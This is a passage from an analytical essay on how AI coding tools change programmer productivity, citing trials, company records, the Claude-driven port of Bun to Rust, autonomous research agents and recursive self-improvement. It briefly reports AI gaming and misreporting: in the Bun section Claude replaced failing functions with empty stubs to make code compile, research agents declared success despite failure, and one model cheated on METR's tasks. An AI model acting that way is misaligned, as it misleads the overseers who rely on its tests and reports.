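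The argument rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose the accidental part takes a share *a* of all the effort, and a perfect tool removes it while the rest takes as long as before. Productivity then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*)

which is 2 if *a* is a half and 5 if *a* is four fifths. It reaches 10 only if *a* is nine tenths, and Brooks thought that compilers and other tools had already removed too much of the accidental work for that.

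AI helps with design and debugging as well as writing code, which breaks one of Brooks's assumptions. The arithmetic still works if we divide the job more finely. When each part takes a share *s* of the time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the overall factor is 1 divided by the sum of all the *s*/*k*. In an invented example, writing code is 40% of a job and becomes 50 times as fast, design and debugging are 50% and become 5 times as fast, and finding out what the client wants is the last 10% and gets no faster. The whole job then becomes 4.8 times as fast. If AI later makes design and debugging 50 times as fast too, the factor rises to 8.5, but no further improvement in coding, design and debugging can push it past 10. There is still a limit, but it now depends on how much work AI leaves to people, which may be much less than what Brooks called essential.

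Some people think programmers will have nothing left to do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, reports on a viral essay by Matt Shumer, the chief executive of an AI company. Shumer claimed that the models of February 2026 could already handle the entire development cycle. He said a developer could describe the desired result and walk away while the model wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the application, tested its features and revised it until it met the model's standards. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "weaponized hype" and objected that Shumer gave no data showing that AI can write complex applications without errors.

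Marcus is right about the data, but there is a better argument for full automation than Shumer's anecdote. Clients often discover what they want only when they see something they don't want. If building a version costs almost nothing, a system can show the client five and let them choose, which replaces much of the careful specification. Software is also well suited to automatic testing, as Nolan's colleague Jeremy Kahn points out. This could greatly reduce the human share of the job. It works less well when software faults take months to show up or the people choosing disagree.

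How much work was left in 2025 and 2026 is an empirical matter, and several groups have tried to measure it.

### Two randomised trials at METR

The best-known experiment, now mostly of historical interest, is a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

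The developers listed 246 real tasks that their projects needed, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Fixing the tasks in advance matters because AI might otherwise just lead people to write longer code or split the same work into more pieces, and either would look like extra output.

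Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and much of what they knew about how things should be done was not written down. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to later models, or to new projects and unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time.

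The finding about self-estimates has held up better than the finding of a slowdown. The programmers had just done the work, many times over, and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Any later claim that relies on programmers' impressions could contain the same error.

METR ran the study again in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

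Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30 to 50% told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to participate.

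All of this removes the people and tasks that gain most from AI, so METR thinks its estimates are too low. The 2025 trial had a milder version of the problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back large, open-ended new projects and tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how far the new figures are too low by correcting for the missing tasks and developers. It raises the overall speedup from about 6% to 20%, using assumptions that deliberately lean towards a large effect. This is useful, but no reanalysis can recover the times for tasks that nobody submitted. Some developers also now run several AI agents at once and do something else while they wait, so "time spent on the task" no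 longer has a clear meaning. Randomised trials of this kind may stop working as the tools improve, because the people who benefit most won't give up AI for half their tasks.

### What programmers say about themselves

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed.

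METR was more interested in how much AI increased the value of what people produced. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the research hardly benefits, because the researcher would never have spent two days on the dashboard. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

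There are good reasons to discount these numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 trial best, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Respondents also remember a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, during the first trial, whose participants also believed they were gaining. The two groups did different work and answered different questions, so the comparison doesn't prove the survey wrong.

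Records of what people did with AI are more reliable than their memories, but they are also biased. In a small exploratory study, METR (2026) used transcripts to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff saved on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR's researcher treats these estimates as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people choose to use an agent where it helps most, and a task done ten times as fast isn't necessarily worth ten times as much.

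### A company that set out to double its output

A company's records can show what happens over years instead of on single tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it into the product.

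The company hit the target in the tenth month. Active developers went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, a factor of 2.09. The factor was 2.31 by the company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who submitted none.

Not all of this was due to AI, since other things at the company changed too. So He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Other methods for estimating the average effect of adoption give gains from about 14% to 42%, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. Output was about 12% higher when a developer first started using the tools, and the gain grew until output had doubled after nine months.

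A target like this gives developers a reason to inflate their numbers, most obviously by splitting one change into two. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and fixes and new features increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. So the developers probably produced more, although none of these checks measures whether the additional code was worth having.

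The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This helps reconcile the company's experience with the 2025 trial, where everybody worked on large, mature projects.

Human review did not keep up with the growth in code. Company-wide, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

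The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. That is somewhat reassuring, but this measure wouldn't detect code that works today and that nobody will understand in two years. A company that reviews less code may also notice fewer mistakes. The researchers claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

They describe the case as closer to an upper bound than an average. The company was enthusiastic about AI, had many new projects and put no limit on spending, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month for Claude Code alone. Even so, doubling output per developer is evidence that AI can take over a large part of a programmer's work, though not that the company needed fewer programmers. If total output grew 3.1-fold and output per active developer grew 2.09-fold, the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of them were managers,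 who had written little code before and whose output rose the most.

### From code written to software used

Pull requests are an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effects of AI beyond that stage. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had been active exactly a year earlier. Controls from the same year would have been less reliable, because many of them might have been using AI privately.

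They divide the tools into autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table shows the increase in each kind of output about five to seven months after adoption. A commit is a small bundle of changes that a developer records together, a repository holds one project, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

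| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

The columns add up to the headline increases of about 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Because the columns come from different groups of developers, the totals are best read as rough estimates for someone who uses all the tools. The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. It also covers only the small minority of developers who had published a release shortly before they adopted AI.

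Developers who adopt a new tool may just be starting a busy period, so their output might have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked this by applying the same method to two products without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise after developers subscribed to one product and rose 23% after they adopted the other, far less than after they adopted interactive agents. That makes the effect on commits hard to dismiss. The effect on releases is about the same size as the possible bias in commits, so I would put much less weight on it.

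Why do the gains shrink so much? Somebody has to combine the new code with the old, review it, test it, decide that it is ready and publish it. If those steps take as long as before, more code mostly means a longer queue. Demirer and colleagues put this into a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other, as more flour is for eggs. With their estimated weights, a stage of this kind can be written as

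*Y* = (0.75 × *X*^−3 + 0.25 × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the output of the previous stage, *H* is human effort at this stage, and everything is a multiple of its level before AI. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25.

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so *X* is 3.28. With *H* still at 1, the formula gives 1.54, an increase of 54% in files, compared with a measured 51%. Feeding each result into the next stage gives an increase of about 9% in releases, compared with a measured 10%. If lines of code were unlimited, files would increase by 59% and releases still by only a little over 9%, so in this model autocomplete had already achieved almost all the gains possible from faster typing.

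Agents did better than that because they also help with later stages, such as preparing a pull request. The model's ceiling therefore rises whenever AI takes over another stage, and Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if that continues. They fitted only two numbers to a handful of averages, and they don't claim to have found the true production process.

The number of new applications published has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four large marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The data don't show whether the additional applications are poor or people need longer to find them. They also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, which can be very valuable even with only twelve users.

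An earlier estimate shows a similar gap. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the contributions of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this had raised output, measured in online contributions, by 3.6%.

The two larger studies differ on why the gain grows with time. In the study by He and colleagues, it rose as developers gained experience with the tools, but the researchers couldn't separate this from the arrival of better models. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among people who adopted Claude Code right after its launch levelled off, then jumped when Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. This suggests that the models mattered more than practice, but these people were also gaining practice as time passed,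 so the question remains open. The answer matters for forecasting because a gain from practice will level off once people have learned the tools, while a gain from better models should keep growing as long as the models improve.

### Jobs for programmers

None of these studies was designed to measure whether companies employ fewer programmers. Higher output per person could raise or lower employment, depending on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose each programmer produces *g* times as much, the price falls in proportion, and demand has a constant price elasticity *e*. Employment is then multiplied by *g*^(*e* − 1). With a 30% gain in output per programmer, employment rises by 30% if *e* is 2 and falls by about 12% if *e* is 0.5. The decades after FORTRAN resemble the first case, in which employment rises. The flat use of new applications in the marketplaces is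 weak evidence for the second, but it covers only consumer software over a few months.

American official statistics count "computer programmers" separately from "software developers". Programmers mostly write code to someone else's specification, while developers also design the software. The number of programmers fell from about half a million around 2000 to about 121,000 in 2024. Most of that fall came before AI tools could write useful code, and part of it is a change in job titles. Meanwhile, developers became far more numerous. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that between 2024 and 2034 the number of programmers would shrink by another 6%, while the number of developers and testers would grow by 15%. The job of only turning specifications into code has been disappearing for a quarter of a century, and AI is likely to end it, but it was already a small part of the profession.

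Younger workers may be at greater risk. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of software developers in that age group had dropped by nearly 20% from its peak, while employment of older developers had held steady. One would expect this pattern if AI did the simple tasks that companies used to give to beginners.

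I doubt that AI explains all of the decline, because it began when programmers had little more than autocomplete and chatbots, and autocomplete raised releases by only about 10%. Software companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates then rose sharply. Remote work may have contributed too, because beginners learn a lot from the people around them and are harder to train at a distance. The Stanford economists compared workers within the same firms, which accounts for shocks that hit a whole company but not for changes that affect junior programmers in particular. Employers might also have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, in which case AI would have affected jobs before it affected output.

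Vredenburgh and Wong (2026), in *Will AI replace coders*, warn against inferring job losses directly from what a model can do. They point to virtual reality, which technology leaders once promoted as the future of office work but most companies never adopted widely. The comparison is weak for programming, where AI adoption is already very high, but the general warning holds. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports Demirer's view that companies should make their teams smaller, then either move people to the stages that hold up the work or run more teams on more projects. A company could respond to the same productivity gain by dismissing half its programmers or none of them.

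### What people still do

By early 2026 many programmers at leading companies had stopped typing code. Nolan reports that Gustav Söderström, one of Spotify's chief executives, said the company's best developers hadn't written a line of code since December, and that engineers could ask for a fix from their phones on the way to work and merge it before they arrived. Programmers still decided what to ask for, which is part of the work Brooks called essential, as is noticing that a request is a bad idea.

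Fitting new code into an existing system also still takes people, especially when the knowledge needed isn't written down. In preliminary tests alongside the 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found that agents working alone could often get the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the project's conventions. Later models are much better at this. But Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that AI can clear a bottleneck only if the process doesn't depend on "technical or institutional knowledge". The small gains in older projects at the company that He and colleagues studied are consistent with that claim.

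Reviewing code is becoming the main job for some programmers, and many of them dislike it. Coders told Vredenburgh and her research partner Marco Meyer that they feared turning into "babysitters" for AI. AI reviewers can do some of this work, as they did at that company, but they may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Somebody also has to decide which changes are safe to approve without human review.

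A person also has to answer for the result. When software loses a customer's data, the customer wants somebody who can explain what happened, fix it and bear the consequences. A database manager told the interviewers that "the ultimate output is my responsibility". Vredenburgh and Wong observe that it is hard to take responsibility for work that you did not produce and don't fully understand. In the records that He and colleagues analysed, humans approved about half of all pull requests in April 2026 without a single comment, and human reviewers wrote something on fewer than half as many.

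## Projects that AI systems carried out largely on their own

In the productivity studies, a person usually guided the AI step by step. In some projects in 2025 and 2026, people set the task, left AI systems to work for days, and judged the result at the end. These projects better show how far a system gets before someone has to step in. But each is a single case, and the people who describe it often have a stake in it. People are also less likely to write up failures, so the cases are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

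### Translating half a million lines of code

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 and wrote the first version in about a year, in a language called Zig. Zig programmers must release memory themselves when a program no longer needs it, and mistakes in doing this had caused many of Bun's crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, while Sumner alone supervised. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

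Sumner made the two main decisions himself, which were to have Claude translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old, even where Rust offered something better. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Another document set out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the procedure on three files before using it on all 1,448.

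Unlike most programming projects, his also started with a finished program that already did what the new one should do. Bun's developers had written its tests, which contain more than a million checks, in TypeScript. The tests don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so he could use the same tests to check the Rust version. Together, the old code and the tests specified the new program far more completely than a client normally would.

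Claude worked in loops in which one copy translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner ran about 50 of these workflows over the 11 days, at most four at once, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the busiest times. None of the first draft worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and Claude worked on those first and then on the failing tests. Two days after the first run of the full test suite on Bun's servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

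Two minutes into the main run, copies of Claude began to interfere with each other's work through the system that stores versions of the code. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiles, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. He corrected both problems by changing the instructions and letting Claude continue. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and adjusting the process, so supervision was close to a full-time job for someone who knew the program extremely well.

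By the end, every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner reports that Claude had not deleted or skipped any. The port still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. One came from a placeholder number that Claude had left in the code. It lowered a limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the new limit. Most of the other faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

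The port took 11 days to pass the tests, but eight weeks after it was complete, Bun's users could still get it only as a preview, not a finished release. Anthropic, however, had already built it into Claude Code in June. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files. This independently confirms that the port is in wide use, but it doesn't show how good the code is.

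Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. On that estimate, the port was about 33 times as fast and took about a hundredth of the human labour. It cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Nobody can check the estimate, and programmers have misjudged such estimates before, but even if it is three times too high, the port was about 11 times as fast. The gain in useful output is harder to judge, because Sumner says the team would never have done the port by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time instead.

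### Papers that people have to judge

A software port is correct if it behaves like the original, but a research paper has no original to match, so somebody has to judge whether the question was worth asking and whether the experiments answer it.

Early projects relied on anonymous peer review to judge the work. Sakana AI built AI Scientist-v2, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. Its developers submitted three of its papers for review at a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. Chris Lu and co-authors described the pipeline in *Nature* in March 2026. Chan and colleagues call it an early proof of concept, which seems about right, since workshops accept papers more readily than the conferences that host them.

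A single acceptance doesn't prove much, as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, and developers don't have to report rejections. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of getting in by luck, someone who submits three has a 49% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.8³), and someone who submits ten has an 89% chance. The AI Scientist team did disclose how many papers it submitted, so readers can take this into account.

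In January 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra described four attempts to have a pipeline of six AI agents produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. Three failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. The agents' recurring faults included declaring success despite obvious failure, losing track of earlier work, and showing poor judgment in designing experiments.

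Kirgis and colleagues chose different judges. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, gave it to an AI agent, and asked an author of each paper to review the agent's work. In this setup, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer and the reviewer has already spent months on the question. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works on tables have drifted away from the data it was built for.

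The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional credit for graphics chips, and full access to a computer and the internet.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired broken servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. When Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. People did step in to patch a bug in the scaffolding, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable final draft.

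Both reviewers rejected the results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled those the human authors had started with. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind was possible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

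The system was better at recognising bad work than at repairing it. It included a separate AI reviewer, which read each draft and accepted none over about fifteen rounds. The reviewer raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later named. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more accurate but no more interesting.

If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, a company could use their verdicts as a score for training models. This experiment doesn't show whether they can, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

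Kirgis and colleagues went through the agents' logs and found no significant attempt to pass off bad results as good ones. The agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, cheated on METR's tasks. The difference may be that these agents had no hidden test or answer key to exploit.

A repeat of the experiment on tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffolding, went wrong in similar ways. This agent found and used real data that had drifted, while the previous agent had mostly relied on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out ideas before it began to test one properly.

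These results warrant caution because the sample was only two papers, the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The researchers also couldn't test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic limits that model's abilities in AI research. However, reviewer bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, since the agents' own AI reviewer also rejected the papers and both exceeded the conference's page limit.

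It is less clear how much the failure matters for AI progress. Members of the same group had earlier seen an agent with a similar setup and an older Claude model build and publish an iPhone app, so the weakness seems specific to open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of raising a score on a known measure. If most of it is raising scores, as Patel suggests, agents like these could speed up AI progress a great deal even if they never write a good paper.

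### Research with a score

Agents do much better when a computer can score each attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is an early example that is now mostly of historical interest. People supply a starting program and code that scores new versions of it. A language model proposes changes, the system runs and scores each result, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes.

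Google reported that AlphaEvolve had made one operation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini, so this was a small case of AI helping to improve its successor. It also illustrated Brooks's arithmetic. Making an operation 23% faster saves about 19% of its time. Since that was 1% of the total, the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, and even reducing its time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

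In April 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious project, on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a stand-in for this, in which a weak model supplies the answers used to train a stronger one. The usual score is the share of the possible gain that the training achieves,

(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

where *W* is the performance of the weak model, *C* is that of the strong model after training on correct answers, and *S* is that of the strong model after training on the weak model's answers. A score of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

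Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that two human researchers made modest progress on the problem in about a week, while a group of AI agents came close to solving it in more than 800 hours of combined work. Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as much working time. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of skill per hour, but it is more informative about what a company can get done, because a company can run many agents at once far more easily than it can hire ten times as many specialists. People still chose the problem, and a method that scores well in one setup may not work on other models or data.

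Kirgis and colleagues list a project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat its human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun, whereas METR's agents had done worse than people. The two findings may be compatible, because Prime Intellect ran a large automated search through training configurations, while METR compared people and agents at equal cost.

An agent with a reliable score can make up for poor judgment by trying hundreds of things and keeping whatever works. Without one, it has to decide whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because the experiment was flawed, and the agents in the shadow evaluation did worst at this. The port of Bun fits the same explanation. Claude could use the compiler and the tests to find what was still wrong at nearly every step, and the faults that remained were ones that neither had detected.

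It's also possible that the scored problems were easier. A handful of cases can't rule that out, but the shadow evaluation is some evidence against it, because the same agent did both kinds of work on the same project. The agent could keep working on a broken server until the error message went away, but it had no comparable signal for whether its data were good enough, and it stopped far too early.

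### Getting better, and getting better at improving

People often describe projects that use AI to improve AI systems as recursive self-improvement. But a system can improve without becoming better at making further improvements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to Yudkowsky, who reserved the term for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that giving AI a larger part in research doesn't demonstrate recursive self-improvement, and that a better component doesn't necessarily make the whole system better at research.

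Researchers could test the difference, at least in principle, by comparing versions of an AI system from before and after a round of improvement. Each version would get the same budget to improve the same third system. If the old version raised the third system's score by five points and the new one raised it by eight, the AI system would have become better at improving other systems. To sustain itself, the process would have to keep producing such gains round after round.

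Even real recursion can stall. Suppose each round brings *k* times the gain of the one before. If *k* is less than 1, the total gain approaches the first gain divided by (1 − *k*), and progress effectively stops. With *k* at one half, a first gain of 10 points leads to a total of only 20. One successful round is therefore little evidence of what will happen in the long run, and an experiment needs enough rounds to show whether the gains are growing or shrinking.

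The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code. Its name refers to a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are not feasible for realistic programs, so the newer system selects agents by their scores on coding tests instead. Its developers reported that the score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

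The developers also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved successors, made all the modifications. That version also got better but ended below 40%. The difference suggests that better agents made better modifications, which is recursive improvement on a small scale. It could be partly luck, since the runs are expensive and the developers could do only a few. The language model inside the agents and parts of the search procedure stayed the same throughout, so the system could improve the software around the model but not the model itself.

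*A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) discusses HyperAgents, a system that merges the agent doing the task with the agent that improves it. The paper points out that if part of the improver never changes, whatever it improves inherits that part's limitations, and adding another improver on top only moves the problem up a level.

AIDE², which the company Weco published in 2026, has two loops. The inner loop runs machine learning experiments automatically. The outer loop changes the tools and instructions that the inner loop uses, tests the changes on separate benchmarks, and keeps the ones that score better. AIDE² therefore improves a tool that itself makes improvements, which goes further than making a system better at a fixed task. It would be fully recursive only if the improved inner loop took over the outer loop's work and did it better.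 Kirgis and colleagues count AIDE² among the projects in which AI outperformed human experts.

Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar without a benchmark to guide the work. After their pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to improve the scaffolding so that the agents wouldn't repeat their mistakes. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped rules in and out, but none of this seemed to address the main problems. Scaffolding is software, which models are very good at writing, but the difficult part was working out from a few long, messy logs what had gone wrong.

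A-Evolve-Training works on the model itself instead of the software around it. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports modest gains for a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the process is building on itself or using up the easy gains.

Models also struggle with a simpler kind of self-improvement, learning from their own experience. In an Epoch AI experiment that Kirgis and colleagues cite, leading models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played a complex board game and could keep notes on what they learned, but they were no better at it after 30 trials.

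*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares this work to the attempt to create life from ordinary chemicals. Biologists have tried for seventy years and have made many of the components, but they haven't made anything that lives and reproduces. The paper argues that improving parts of an AI system under human direction is likewise very different from setting up a process that sustains itself. The paper adds that biologists at least know living things are possible, whereas nobody has seen a machine that keeps improving its own ability to improve.

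The comparison is a useful warning against adding up components, but it makes the goal seem stranger than it is. Scientists and engineers already use their tools to build better ones, and AI systems could join that process gradually, taking over one task at a time. None of the experiments so far has shown whether they could eventually keep it going without people.

### A scale for self-improving systems

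In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposed a scale for such claims in a preprint called "The Last AI Built by Humans". The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes its five levels:

1. AI carries out upgrades that humans have designed.
2. AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
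3. AI decides what to learn next.
4. AI also decides how to adapt after its release.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers by level. They placed 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5, the last stage. A paper can qualify for Level 5 with a small system that changes its own improvement procedure, even if the system gains little by doing so, so these papers don't show that the last stage has arrived. Sustaining gains over successive generations of models remains an open problem, according to The Rundown AI.

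The levels describe how much of the process AI controls, not how fast it goes. AI could transform the field at Level 1 by carrying out human-designed upgrades a hundred times as fast as people can, while a Level 5 system might redesign its own training and get worse. The scale doesn't measure independence from people either, because even at Level 5 people may set the objectives, protect the tests from tampering and veto a release.

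The preprint treats coding as the clearest route up the scale because tests give immediate feedback on code changes. The port of Bun shows how far AI can get with coding when the tests are good and someone has already decided what the program should do. A company building a better AI model has no finished version to compare it with, so it depends on evaluations, which the models in METR's November update could not yet design well.

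## What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies can see how far AI has taken over their research, and Anthropic and OpenAI published a good deal about it in 2026. Their figures are almost the only evidence from inside the companies. But each company chooses what to count, so two similar percentages can measure quite different things.

### How much of the code AI writes

Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than 25% of its new code, which its engineers then reviewed and accepted. The share had reached 50% by early 2026 and has since risen to 75%. The percentage doesn't distinguish lines that autocomplete finished for a programmer from files that an agent wrote on its own.

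Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's production software as of May 2026. The company's leaders have also estimated Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The lower figure probably understates Claude's share, because Anthropic's method misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and other automatic tools produced some of the rest.

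The total has grown enormously at the same time. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This changes what the 80% means. If an engineer merges eight times as much as before and a fifth of it doesn't come from Claude, that fifth alone is 1.6 times the engineer's entire output in 2024. The sum is rough, since it applies a company-wide share to a typical engineer, but it shows that AI could write 80% of the code without people writing any less than they used to. (Many of them do write less. One employee had not written any code for about five months.)

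Anthropic says the factor of eight is almost certainly higher than the true gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would not have paid for that, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's work.

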